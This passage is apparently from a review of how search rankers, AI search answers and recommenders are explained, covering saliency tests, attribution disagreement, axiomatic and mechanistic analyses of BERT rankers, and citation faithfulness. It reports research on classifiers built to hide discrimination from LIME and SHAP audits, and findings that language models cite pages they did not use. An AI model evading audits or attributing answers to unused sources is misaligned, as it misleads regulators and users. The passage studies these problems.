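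Randomising the network's layers changed the maps from plain gradients and from GradCAM, which uses gradients at a late layer. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced practically the same map no matter how many layers were randomised. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without any training.

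The outline of a bird remained visible in the Integrated Gradients maps after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, but the signs of the attributions became unrelated to the originals almost immediately. Someone who only looked at the maps could easily mistake them for valid explanations.

In a companion test, Adebayo and colleagues trained one network on correct labels and another on shuffled ones. The second network memorised its training labels but did no better than chance on new images. If the two networks' heat maps look alike, the maps can't explain the relation between images and labels. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies both tests to networks that locate objects in images, as a self-driving car's perception module does.

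Passing these tests is weak evidence that an attribution matches the model. Even a formula that scrambled the weights into meaningless numbers would pass, because its output would change whenever the weights did. Failing is not conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* found that the results depend on the images and the task, and Guided Backpropagation passed the paper's modified version of the test.

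### When methods disagree

An engineer who distrusts one method might run several and check whether they agree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 said they almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The researchers then compared six methods (LIME, KernelSHAP and four based on gradients) on four datasets.

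For a neural network that classified news articles, most pairs of attribution methods gave the same rank to under 10% of their top 11 words. On the COMPAS data, which has seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for at least some defendants. The methods agreed more on which features were in the top five, but any two lists of five features chosen from seven must share at least three. On images, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely when both used the same patches as inputs, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, had a correlation of 0.001 across pixels.

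Some of this disagreement is harmless. In the linear model above, the gradients are 1 and 5, while Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives 10 and 5. The two methods rank the features in opposite orders, and both are correct, because the gradient describes the effect of a small change and Integrated Gradients divides up the difference from the baseline. Krishna and colleagues found a similar split on COMPAS, where gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad but disagreed strongly with Integrated Gradients. In practice, people often lack a good reason for choosing one chart over another. In 86% of responses to an online study, practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

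### A biased model with innocent explanations

People can also deliberately make attributions fail. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) started with classifiers that decided purely by race or gender. LIME and SHAP examine a model using artificially altered records, which a program can distinguish from real ones. The researchers built classifiers that discriminated on real records but used a harmless feature on the altered ones.

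On the COMPAS data, LIME ranked the harmless feature as the most important in every test case, although the classifier's predictions for real defendants depended on race alone. It did the same on data about crime in US communities, and in 91% of cases on German credit data. SHAP was harder to fool. With one harmless feature, SHAP failed to rank the sensitive feature first in 84% to 100% of cases, depending on the dataset, but with two harmless features this fell to about 70%. The classifiers built to fool SHAP also reproduced the original biased decisions less exactly, matching them on 75% to 91% of real records.

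A regulator who could only query a company's model and used a standard explanation tool could therefore miss severe discrimination. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence. The regulator would do better to compare the model's decisions on real records. For example, tabulating the decisions by race would expose a classifier that decides by race alone.

### What the impossibility theorem proves

Bilodeau and colleagues prove a limit on attribution methods that are complete and linear, as SHAP and Integrated Gradients are. The limit also applies to models that weren't designed to mislead. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of functions that each use one feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model.

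Suppose a ranker scores pages only by how often they contain a query word. A page with ten mentions scores 2, and the baseline, a page with none, scores 0, so completeness requires the attribution to be 2. If the score rises steadily from 0 to 2, an eleventh mention would help. If it climbs to 3 at eight mentions and then falls because the ranker treats heavy repetition as spam, an eleventh mention would hurt. The attribution is the same in both cases, so the page's author can't tell from it whether to add the word or remove it.

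The theorem generalises this. Suppose a user has any rule for deciding, from the attribution alone, whether the output rises or falls as a feature increases near its present value. Let $p_{\text{rise}}$ be the probability that the rule is right for the least favourable model in which the output rises, and $p_{\text{fall}}$ the same for models in which it falls. Then

$$p_{\text{rise}} + p_{\text{fall}} \le 1$$

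and a coin toss already achieves 1. The same limit holds for any other pair of behaviours, such as whether the output reacts to the feature at all.

The proof needs two conditions. First, the feature's possible values must extend beyond the neighbourhood in question, and part of the baseline must lie outside it. Second, the class of possible models must include models with any chosen behaviour near the input and straight-line pieces farther away. Neural networks of moderate size meet this second condition. Adjusting the distant pieces can then give the same attribution to a model that rises near the input and one that falls there.

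This is a worst-case result, and it might not hold for the networks people actually train. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. They used the attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature, within 10% of the feature's range on either side. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

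The theorem does not undermine attributions for linear models, and the gradient still reliably describes the effect of a sufficiently small change. The proof also does not cover a word that can only be present or absent, since such an input has no range of values. Researchers can still test a model by querying it directly. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, for a model with ten features and an output that can't change faster than its inputs, about 20,000 queries would detect over 90% of cases where a 5% change in the features moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms.

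### Narrower questions and present practice

Defenders of attribution can accept most of these findings and claim less for the methods. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats explanations as signals for engineers to use alongside other ways of debugging and validating a model. Bilodeau and colleagues likewise advise users to define their question exactly before choosing a method. Ablation can exactly answer "How far does this page's score fall if I delete these three words?", but "Why did this page rank first?" is too vague for any of the tests above to check. This defence is sound, but it leaves attribution a smaller role, because users can often answer a precise question by running the model on the altered input. Attributions are then most useful for choosing which of thousands of possible alterations to try.

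Researchers still have no standard way to report how good an attribution is. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) found 362 publications that introduce or use automatic measures of explanation quality and sorted the measures into 41 groups. They note that many studies still rely on a few examples that look right. Anand and colleagues make the same complaint about research on search.

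Dembinsky and colleagues also explain why inspecting examples is unreliable. Suppose a heat map for a braking decision highlights an empty stretch of pavement. The driving network may have reacted to the pavement, or it may have reacted to a cyclist that the attribution method failed to highlight. An engineer can't tell which from the map alone, and has to edit the pavement or the cyclist out of the image and run the network again.

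## Search rankers compared with known rules of relevance

Deleting a word and running a ranker again shows how much that word matters on one page, but not the general rule by which the ranker turns words into scores. Researchers can look for such a rule by comparing the ranker with a formula they already understand. The usual choice is BM25, one of the most popular word-matching formulas in search engines. It scores a document $d$ for a query $q$ as

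$$\text{BM25}(q,d) = \sum_{t \in q} \text{IDF}(t) \cdot \frac{\text{TF}(t,d)\,(k_1+1)}{\text{TF}(t,d) + k_1\left(1 - b + b\,\frac{|d|}{L}\right)}$$

The term frequency, $\text{TF}(t,d)$, is the number of times the query word $t$ occurs in the document. The inverse document frequency, $\text{IDF}(t)$, is high for words that few documents contain. The document's length is $|d|$, and $L$ is the average length in the collection. The setting $k_1$ controls how quickly the score levels off as a query word repeats, and $b$ controls how much the formula lowers the scores of long documents. *Investigating the Successes and Failures of BERT for Passage Re-Ranking* (2019) used $k_1 = 1.2$ and $b = 0.75$, the defaults of the search software Elasticsearch.

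Suppose the IDF is 4 for "yoga" and 2 for "chair" (both invented), and a page of average length contains "yoga" three times and "chair" once. The bracket in the denominator equals 1, and the score is

$$4 \times \frac{3 \times 2.2}{3 + 1.2} + 2 \times \frac{1 \times 2.2}{1 + 1.2} \approx 6.29 + 2 = 8.29$$

The first occurrence of "yoga" added 4 points to the page's score, but a fourth would add only 0.48. If the page were twice as long and had the same query words, it would score 6.60.

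BERT clearly ranks results differently from BM25. In the 2019 comparison, query words were less frequent in BERT's results (0.147 against 0.20 on the study's measure), and BM25 had the higher figure for 96% of queries. But a ranker can depend less on repeated query words and still follow some of the same principles.

### Testing a ranker against axioms

Search researchers have written these principles down as retrieval axioms, which are constraints that a sensible ranking formula should satisfy. For example:

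- Of two equally long documents, the one with more occurrences of the query words should score higher.
- Each further occurrence of a query word should add less than the one before.
- Rare query words should count for more than common ones.
- Adding words that are not in the query should not raise the score.
- Words related in meaning to the query should raise the score.

Anyone can check by algebra whether BM25 satisfies an axiom. A neural ranker has too many parameters for that, so Câmara and Hauff (2022), in *Diagnosing BERT with Retrieval Heuristics*, tested one on examples. They tested DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT with 66 million parameters, against nine axioms. Some of the original axioms assume artificial documents only one word long, so Câmara and Hauff relaxed the conditions and looked for real examples in a collection of 3.2 million web pages. For the first axiom above,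 they looked for two pages of roughly equal length, where one had at least as many occurrences of every query word and more in total. DistilBERT passed if it scored that page higher.

DistilBERT followed none of the nine axioms, yet it outperformed query likelihood, an older word-matching method, by 40%. Câmara and Hauff conclude that search needs additional, different axioms, at least for large web collections.

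The test may partly explain the poor results. An axiom describes what should happen when everything else is equal, but two real pages of similar length usually differ in much more than how often they use the search term. A page with six mentions of "yoga" may be a list of products, and a ranker would be right to put it below a useful article with four. The survey *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) reports that a BERT ranker estimated relevance better than BM25 when term frequency was constant, so it must have used other signals. The survey also describes an experiment in which masking rare words changed the ranking more than masking common ones. This agrees with the axiom about rare words, though a word's importance did not always follow its IDF.

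### Rebuilding the order from axioms

Völske, Bondarenko and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Axiomatic Explanations for Neural Ranking Models*, combined 20 axioms instead of testing them one at a time. For any pair of results, each axiom favours one document, the other or neither. For 100 queries on each of two collections, the researchers collected these preferences for pairs of documents from the top 1,000 results. They then trained a random forest (a set of decision trees whose outputs are combined) for each query to predict from the preferences alone which document the ranker had put higher. The table shows the share of unseen pairs that the forests predicted correctly, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

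| Collection | Word-matching formulas | Neural rankers |
|---|---|---|
| Robust04 (news articles) | TF-IDF 0.66, BM25 0.75, PL2 0.78 | MP-COS 0.67, DRMM 0.68, PACRR-DRMM 0.72 |
| MS MARCO (web pages) | TF-IDF 0.60, BM25 0.64, PL2 0.63 | DAI-MaxP 0.59, BERT-3S 0.61 |

The two neural rankers for MS MARCO are based on BERT, and the axioms explain their rankings only a little better than chance. The axioms do almost as badly with BM25, whose whole rule fits on one line, so the poor result for BERT doesn't show that it follows rules nobody has written down. An axiom gives the direction of a preference but not its strength. If one page has more query words and the other is shorter, two axioms conflict, and neither determines which page should rank higher. BM25 resolves the conflict with numbers that the axioms leave out.

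The forests did much better on pairs with very different scores than on pairs with similar ones. This is a serious limitation because users mostly look at the top results, where scores are often close. For the one-word query "piracy", the forests reproduced the rankings well overall, but the axioms agreed poorly with the first ten results of DRMM, one of the neural rankers.

Even a good reconstruction of a ranker's decisions may not reflect how the ranker made them. PL2 counts only exact matches, yet two axioms that reward words of similar meaning were among the three best predictors of its largest score differences. Pages with many exact matches probably also contain many related words, so the forest could use the related words as a stand-in for exact matches. Völske and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations can work for reasons incidental to the ranker's own criteria. The forests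 are also hard to read, with 128 trees up to 20 levels deep.

### Reading information out of the network

In probing, a researcher records the ranker's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to its output) and trains a small model to predict some property from them. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Inverse Document Frequency Information in BERT*, trained a linear model to predict each token's inverse document frequency (IDF), a measure of how rare it is, from the activations at every layer of BERT-based rankers. The predictions were reliable, so the rankers contain information about word rarity.

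But a network can contain information that has no effect on its output. BERT learns to predict missing words before it learns to rank. Information about how common a word is helps with that prediction, so the IDF information could be left over from the earlier training. To find out whether the ranker uses this information, a researcher has to change it and see whether the score changes.

### Intervening on a cross-encoder

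Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. In *Axiomatic Causal Interventions for Reverse Engineering Relevance Computation in Neural Retrieval Models*, Chen, Merullo and Eickhoff (2024) used it to link ranking concepts to specific components of a retrieval model. *How role-play shapes relevance judgment in zero-shot LLM rankers* (2025) applies the technique to language models that judge relevance, swapping activations between runs whose prompts assign different roles.

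Lu, Chen and Eickhoff (2025) give the most detailed account of a ranker's internals in *Pathway to Relevance*. They studied a small cross-encoder, a ranker that reads the query and the document together, and argue that it computes a version of BM25 that also counts words of similar meaning. They focused on its attention heads, the components that move information between tokens.

Their experiments used pairs of documents with one small difference, such as "Quebec is a small city in Canada" with and without an extra "Quebec" at the end. They ran the model on both versions and saved the activations. They ran it again on the shorter version, replacing one head's output with its output from the longer version. If the score moved towards that of the longer version, the head carried information about the extra match. To trace the route, they worked backwards from the final score, letting the change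 reach only one later component at a time and freezing everything else.

They identified four parts of the calculation:

- Thirteen "matching heads" in the early and middle layers connect words in the query to identical words in the document and, more weakly, to related ones. The total attention from a query word to the document works as a soft term frequency.
- Two heads in later layers spread the matching signal of the rarer query words across the whole query. BM25 has nothing equivalent, since it treats each query word independently.
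- The embedding matrix, a table with the starting numbers for every token, stores IDF. Its strongest component has a correlation of −0.71 with the IDF values of the training data.
- Four heads near the end collect the matching signals. Some concentrate on rare query words and others on common ones.

Lu and colleagues then tested these parts separately. When they replaced the matching heads' outputs with average values, the mean score of documents with an extra query word fell from 5.15 to −4.39. The score evidently depends on these heads, although removing all thirteen at once can't show exactly what each one computes. For most matching heads, attention to a query word rose sharply at its first occurrence and only slightly after that, which is consistent with the BM25 formula. The evidence on document length is contradictory, since the researchers report in the main text that attention falls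 as irrelevant sentences accumulate, but in the appendix that attention rises and the score falls.

The test of IDF is more convincing because it provides evidence that the ranker uses the stored IDF, which probing could not. The researchers edited the embedding matrix to make a word such as "computer" look rarer, and the score of a document reading "computer computer computer" went up. Making the word look more common brought the score down. A few edits went against the trend. The researchers also used the edit to weaken offensive words that had raised a document's score. In 80% of 17,537 such cases, the document then ranked below a version without the offensive word.

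To test the whole account, Lu and colleagues tried to predict the cross-encoder's score from these parts alone, using the linear model

$$\hat{s} = \sum_i \bigl(\alpha_i r_i + \beta_i m_i + \gamma_i r_i m_i\bigr)$$

where $r_i$ is the stored IDF of query word $i$ and $m_i$ is its matching score, a weighted sum over the thirteen heads. On unseen pairs of queries and documents, the predictions had a correlation of 0.82 with the real scores, compared with 0.42 for ordinary BM25. Squaring 0.82 gives 0.67, so the reconstruction accounts for about two-thirds of the variation in scores. On data from 12 other collections, the median correlation was 0.84. Lu and colleagues fitted new coefficients for this test, so the general form carried over to new collections but a single fixed formula did not.

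The reconstruction also reportedly reaches 88% of the cross-encoder's ranking quality, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. A model fitted to random features reached 69%, and plain BM25 slightly outperformed the cross-encoder on the same test.

The results are strong evidence that this ranker matches words by meaning and weights them by rarity. It is less certain that it combines the two as BM25 does. The matching scores come from the ranker's own attention, which gives the reconstruction a large advantage over BM25. The linear model also includes IDF and matching as separate terms, so a good fit doesn't prove that the ranker multiplies them. Lu and colleagues accept that other word-matching formulas might fit too. They studied only one model and left out its feed-forward layers, which process each token separately between the attention steps.

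They also suggest that DistilBERT fails the axioms because a ranker that combines several principles can violate any one of them when the others favour a different document.

### Splitting embeddings into features

The retrieval stage is hard to explain when it compares embeddings, because a single number in an embedding rarely has a clear meaning. *Decoding Dense Embeddings* (2025) describes the "superposition hypothesis" that networks can store more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap.

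A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It is a small network that converts an embedding $h$ into a much longer list $z$, in which most entries are zero, and then rebuilds the embedding as $\hat{h}$. In the version that *Latent Terms* (2026) sets out, training minimises

$$\|h - \hat{h}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The first part penalises errors in the rebuilt embedding, and the second penalises using many features at once. *Xetrieval* (2026) instead sets a fixed limit on the number of active features. It then uses a language model to describe each feature, based on the texts that activate it most strongly.

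These features can explain a search score if the engine computes the score as the dot product of the embeddings of the query, $q$, and the document, $h$. Since the autoencoder rebuilds the document's embedding as $\hat{h} = Wz + c$, where column $w_j$ of $W$ is the direction of feature $j$ and $c$ is a constant,

$$q \cdot h = \sum_j z_j\,(q \cdot w_j) + q \cdot c + q \cdot (h - \hat{h})$$

Each term of the sum except the last is one feature's contribution, and the last is the part of the score that the autoencoder missed. If two pages' scores differ by 0.02 and their missing parts differ by more than that, the features may not explain which page came first. *Decoding Dense Embeddings* checks for this kind of loss by measuring how well search still works with the rebuilt embeddings. *Latent Terms* argues that researchers can easily extract a vocabulary from embeddings and use it in place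 of words in the BM25 formula.

A plausible description of a feature can be inaccurate. For example, a language model might label a feature "yoga" when the feature responds to any text about exercise classes. One way to test a label is to increase the feature's activation and see whether the output changes as expected. *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models* (2025) applied this test to recommenders that predict a user's next choice from the order of earlier ones, and reported that the effects consistently matched the interpretations.

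Other researchers use the features to correct or control a recommender. *Opening the Black Box* (2025) applies them to popularity bias, the tendency to recommend items that are already popular, and *From Knots to Knobs* (2026) aims to make recommendations steerable. *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (2026) argues that feature attribution can explain individual predictions but typically doesn't reveal how a recommender's embeddings are organised.

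### Rankers that people can read directly

A developer can avoid much of this investigation by building a readable ranker. Zhuang and colleagues built an additive one that scored about two points below an opaque network on the Web30K benchmark. When they fed its sub-scores into an opaque network, the combined model was no longer readable, but it scored 48.21 for the first ten results, compared with 47.31 for the opaque network alone.

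The training objective mattered more than the restriction to readable curves. An additive model trained to predict each document's relevance label scored 33.55 for the first five results, while the same kind of model trained to put documents in the right order scored 43.29. Training for order also made it possible to judge a feature's importance from its plot, because features whose curves had a large range tended to matter most for ranking quality.

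Zhuang and colleagues simplified the curves further by replacing each with a few straight lines. This reduced the computing time per query from 48 to 2 milliseconds and lowered the score for the first ten results by about one point, to 44.15. The score for the top result alone fell more, from 44.31 to 41.63. The lines fit worst where the training data were sparse, and the researchers suggest that high-scoring documents may lie there.

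An additive ranker is only as easy to understand as its inputs. A BM25 score is a suitable input because people can trace it to individual words. If a developer adds a score from a neural text model, the ranker's curve for that score shows how much it affects the ranking, but not how the neural model computed it.

Rankers that select passages have a similar limit. DAI-MaxP, one of the BERT-based rankers that Völske and colleagues studied, scores each passage of a document separately and gives the document the highest of these scores. An engineer can identify the decisive passage with certainty, since removing any other would leave the document's score unchanged, but can't see why BERT scored that passage highest. Dai and Callan developed this approach, and Câmara and Hauff list their work among the BERT rankers that outperform well-tuned older methods. A ranker can therefore select passages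 and still perform well, although that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the selection itself.

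## Sources cited in AI-generated search answers

Many search engines now use a language model to write an answer and link its sentences to web pages. A page can agree with a sentence without having been used to produce it, so these citations do not necessarily show where the answer came from, even though they appear to.

### How an answer gets its citations

The engine turns the user's question into one or more search queries. "Can I do yoga with a bad knee?" might become "chair yoga knee pain" and "yoga poses to avoid with knee injury". It ranks pages for these queries and gives the best passages, along with the question, to a language model, which writes the answer. Engineers call this process retrieval-augmented generation. The model also learned facts during training, and it can answer from those even when the passages contain the answer.

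Some models write citations while writing the answer, producing a marker such as "[2]" just as they produce any other text. Other systems finish the answer first, then search for pages that match its sentences. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls citations added afterwards unfaithful by design, because they can't reflect how the model produced the answer. Citations written with the answer may be faithful, but they aren't guaranteed to be.

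A reader may want to know whether a cited page supports the sentence, whether it influenced the sentence, and why the search engine retrieved that page rather than another. Suppose a model writes that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a page that contains this fact. The model may have taken the fact from the page, or generated it from what it learned in training and then found a matching page. The answer and citation would be the same in either case, so opening the page shows a reader whether it supports the sentence, but not whether it influenced it.

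### Whether the page supports the sentence

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defines two measures of how well citations support an answer. Citation recall is the share of factual sentences that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their sentence. Human judges assessed four engines on 1,450 queries in early 2023 and found an average recall of 51.5% and an average precision of 74.5%.

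*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) audited AI Overviews, the generated answers that Google puts above its ordinary results, by running 55,393 trending searches from the United States in March and April 2026. Overviews appeared for 13.7% of all searches and 64.7% of those phrased as questions. A language model split the overviews into 98,020 separate claims and compared each claim with the text of the cited pages.

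| Result | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Clearly supported | 84.6% |
| Supported in broader or less specific terms | 4.4% |
| Cited pages conflict with each other | 1.4% |
| Contradicted by a cited page | 2.7% |
| Not addressed by any cited page | 7.0% |

About 11% of claims lacked proper support. For example, one overview described Artemis II as orbiting the Moon, but according to a page it cited, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

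Two people checked 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98, so the model was probably reliable. The test was lenient in counting support from any page cited in the overview, even if the link beside the claim led elsewhere. However, the researchers didn't collect text from social media and video sites. YouTube, Facebook and Instagram were among the four most cited sites, so some of the unsupported 7% may have had support there. The result isn't directly comparable with Liu and colleagues' figures, which cover whole sentences and the citations attached to them.

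A test by the startup Oumi for The New York Times seems to give a much worse result. According to The Indian Express' *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?*, Oumi ran 4,326 searches in October and again in February, after Google had upgraded the underlying model from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. Accuracy rose from 85% to 91%. But Sims reports in *Google's AI search is producing millions of wrong answers every day* that the share of overviews not fully supported by their links also rose, from 37% to 56%. (The Indian Express gives the later figure as "more than half" and applies it only to accurate answers.) Answers could improve while citations got worse if the newer model relied more on memory, but the test can't show whether it did. Google objected that the benchmark contains errors and doesn't resemble real searches. Oumi also used AI to check the answers, which could have introduced more errors.

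Oumi's 56% is a share of answers, while the audit's 11% is a share of claims, so the two figures can be consistent. The overviews in the audit contained about 13 claims each. If each claim had an independent 11% chance of lacking support, 78% of overviews would contain at least one unsupported claim. Real errors probably cluster in particular overviews, which would lower that figure.

A support score also depends on which text the checker reads. To save computation, some systems summarise the retrieved pages before the model writes its answer. *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mody, 2026) reports that, in one such system, citation precision was 0.86 against the summaries but only 0.12 against the source text. These numbers come from an automatic checker that nobody has calibrated against human judgement. Still, a developer who checked the answer only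 against the summaries could badly overestimate how well the pages support it.

Even when a cited source fully supports an AI-generated answer, the answer is only as reliable as that source. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) describes an audit of four AI search engines with 712 queries on politics, health and the environment. A detection tool classified about 16% of the unique cited sources as AI-generated.

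### Whether the page influenced the sentence

Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the cited page supports the statement and helped to cause it. They tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer with citations. The model answered real questions using five passages from Wikipedia. The researchers then took a short phrase the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different passage and ran the model again.

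The phrase appeared in the new answer in 63% to 70% of cases. In those cases, the model cited the altered passage for the phrase 12% of the time when the passage was a random one. It did so 57% of the time when the passage was relevant but the model hadn't cited it before, and 55% of the time when the model had cited it for something else.

Command R+ evidently places many citations by matching words. But ordinary web pages don't have phrases from the model's answer pasted into them, so the 57% isn't an estimate of how many everyday citations are unfaithful. The experiment also doesn't show that the answers came from memory, since the model could have taken the answer from the right passage and then cited the wrong one.

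The size of the effect also depends on the model and the data. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller open model. They added four words from the model's own sentence to a relevant passage that it hadn't cited, and left the original source in place. The citation moved to the altered passage for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on three sets of questions about Wikipedia passages, but for only 2.9% on a set with ordinary web text.

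They also added a control that the first study lacked, running the model without the added words. For passages that the model hadn't cited before, the control rate was zero, so the added words caused the whole effect. For passages that the model had already cited for another sentence, counting citations anywhere in the answer gave a rate of 79% to 90% with the added words and 100% without them. The high rate with the added words was therefore entirely due to the fact that they had chosen passages that the model already cited.

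Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that a model that has to answer from the passages might reasonably cite the altered one, since it does contain the added words. They haven't checked by hand how often this defence applies. It doesn't work for their main example, in which the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. When the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead of the article on Ledger. The added words don't name a role, so they don't support the answer.

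*Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tested whether answers came from memory by changing the facts in the passages. If the passages and the answer both gave 1977 as the year of a film, the researchers replaced it with 1952 in every passage and title and asked again. A model that then answered 1952 had used the passages, while one that still answered 1977 had relied on memory.

In six open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims that could be classified came from the model's memory. The four larger models still gave citations for 89% to 100% of these claims, about the same share as for claims taken from the passages. A citation therefore did not indicate that the model had used the cited page.

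These rates depend heavily on the details of the test. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was 4.6% when the new date was two to five years from the true one and 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years away. Part of the higher figure is probably due to the model sensibly rejecting absurd dates. An earlier version of the test left the original dates in the passage titles, which roughly doubled the measured rates. All the models were small by commercial standards. The rate rose with size within the Qwen family, but nobody has used this test to check whether the trend continues in the models behind large search engines.

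Abbas and colleagues found that automatic support checkers were no better than chance at detecting claims a model had made from memory. They attribute this to the model picking citations that agree with what it has written. That explanation fits ordinary searches, where the page and the model's memory usually agree, but their experiment replaced the remembered value in every passage. A good checker should have noticed the contradiction between the claim and the passage, so the result may reflect the weakness of the checkers as much as the limits of checking support.

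Activation patching, which researchers have also used on search rankers, provides some evidence about how models decide to cite. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B with either a relevant passage or an irrelevant one. The model's decision to cite depended heavily on whether the same name, such as "Uganda", appeared in both the passage and the question. Its internal state at the answer word mattered less than the researchers had expected. They suggest that the model may decide on the citation in a separate process that runs alongside answering. But they didn't trace how it produced the answer, so this remains a hypothesis about one small model.

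### Removing passages

An engineer can also test whether a passage influenced a sentence in the answer by removing the passage and generating the answer again. If the sentence disappears or changes, the passage probably influenced it. Because a new answer may only be worded differently, *ContextCite* (2024) measures how much removing the passage changes the probability of the original sentence. One of its experiments counts a source as relevant if removing it changes this probability by a factor of at least two.

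Suppose the engine retrieved passages A, B and C and answered, "The bridge opened in 1932." The table gives invented probabilities for that sentence.

| Passages the model receives | If only A gives the date | If A and B both give it |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| B and C | 0.30 | 0.88 |
| A and C | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| A and B | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| C only | 0.30 | 0.30 |

If only A gives the date, removing it cuts the probability to a third, and the test correctly identifies A. If A and B both give it, removing either one has almost no effect, because the model can still get the date from the other. No passage would appear to matter in the test, although removing both lowers the probability by 0.60. Ablation has the same problem with interchangeable words in a ranker. Pages on the same topic often repeat each other, so this problem is likely to be common in search. Shapley values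 would give A and B about 0.30 each.

Removing each of eight passages in turn takes nine runs of the model, including one with all the passages. Testing every combination would take 256. Finding which sentence mattered takes many more runs than finding which passage did, because a few web pages can contain hundreds of sentences. *AttriBoT* (2024) limited some texts in its experiments to ten paragraphs because running the model for every removal was impractical for longer ones.

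*ContextCite* reduces the computation needed by applying LIME's approach to random sets of removed sources. The fitting method favours explanations that involve few sources, and a language model often relies on only a few, so *ContextCite* can work with fewer runs than there are sources, according to *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025). Some of the random sets will include both A and B, which reveals their joint effect. Abbas and colleagues put the number of runs at 32 to 256 per claim. The method in *Attributing Response to Context* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) removes one sentence at a time and compares the language model's predicted probabilities for the words of the answer with and without it. It needs no fitted model.

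Removing passages is also a poor way to detect answers that come from the model's memory. Abbas and colleagues compared several methods on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Removing one passage at a time scored between 0.54 and 0.67, depending on the language model, and ContextCite scored 0.51 on the one model they tested it with. Comparing the model's predictions for the disputed date or number when it had all the passages and when it had none worked better, with an average score of 0.79.

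Even this signal isn't accurate enough to use for warning users. At best, 45% of the claims it flagged came from memory, so most warnings would have been false. The signal measures whether a model can answer from memory, but a model that can may still rely on the passages it is given. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original date or number without passages for 220 of the claims, but it followed the altered passages for 191 of these.

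### Why the engine retrieved this page

Removing passages can't explain why the engine chose them. In the audit of AI Overviews, 29.8% of the cited domains didn't appear on the first page of ordinary results for the same search. Xu and colleagues conclude that Google selects sources for overviews by a different process from its ordinary ranking. But Google could produce the same pattern with the same ranking model by rewriting the query, since a page that ranks first for "chair yoga knee pain" may rank much lower for the user's original question. Someone who sees only the two sets of results can't tell which explanation is correct.

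The cited domains also had a higher average credibility score than the ordinary results (0.73 against 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1). Google may favour credible sources for overviews, or some other preference may happen to have this effect. Only 60% of the cited links and 49% of the ordinary ones had a score.

The citations in an AI-generated search answer don't show which pages the engine retrieved but left out. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) describes a study by Strauss and others that distinguishes the pages an AI search system apparently visited from those it cited. To explain why one page was cited and another wasn't, an investigator would need the engine's rewritten queries, the pages it retrieved for each query and the scores it gave those pages.

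## Explaining a recommendation by the user's past behaviour

Unlike a search engine, a social media feed usually has no query to work from, so its ranker relies heavily on what the user has watched, liked and skipped. Researchers often explain a recommendation by citing one or more of these actions, which a user will recognise more easily than numbers in an embedding. Most of this research covers online shops and film services, whose recommenders have much the same task as a feed's.

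### Similar items and similar users

The most familiar explanation is "because you watched" followed by a title. It comes from item-based collaborative filtering, a method that compares items by the people who used them. If $n_a$ people watched film $a$, $n_b$ watched film $b$ and $n_{ab}$ watched both, a common measure of their similarity is

$$\text{sim}(a,b) = \frac{n_{ab}}{\sqrt{n_a\, n_b}}$$

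If 400 people watched one film, 100 watched another and 80 watched both, the similarity between the films is 80/√(400 × 100), or 0.4. A simple recommender scores a new film by adding up its similarities to everything the user has watched. Suppose these are 0.4 for one film, 0.3 for another and 0.05 for each of ten more, for a total of 1.2. "Because you watched" the first film is then a faithful but partial explanation, since that film contributed a third of the score.

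The user-based version finds people with similar histories and recommends what they liked. *Display Content, Display Methods and Evaluation Methods of the HCI* (Li, Xu et al., 2025) describes an early explanation of this kind, a chart for the film site MovieLens that showed how similar users had rated the recommended film.

A neural recommender doesn't add up similarities in this way. The company that runs it can still search the user's history for the film most similar to the recommended one and show the same sentence. But the explanation is then post-hoc, and that film may have had little effect on the score. Users can't tell from the wording which kind of explanation they are reading.

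### Paths through a graph

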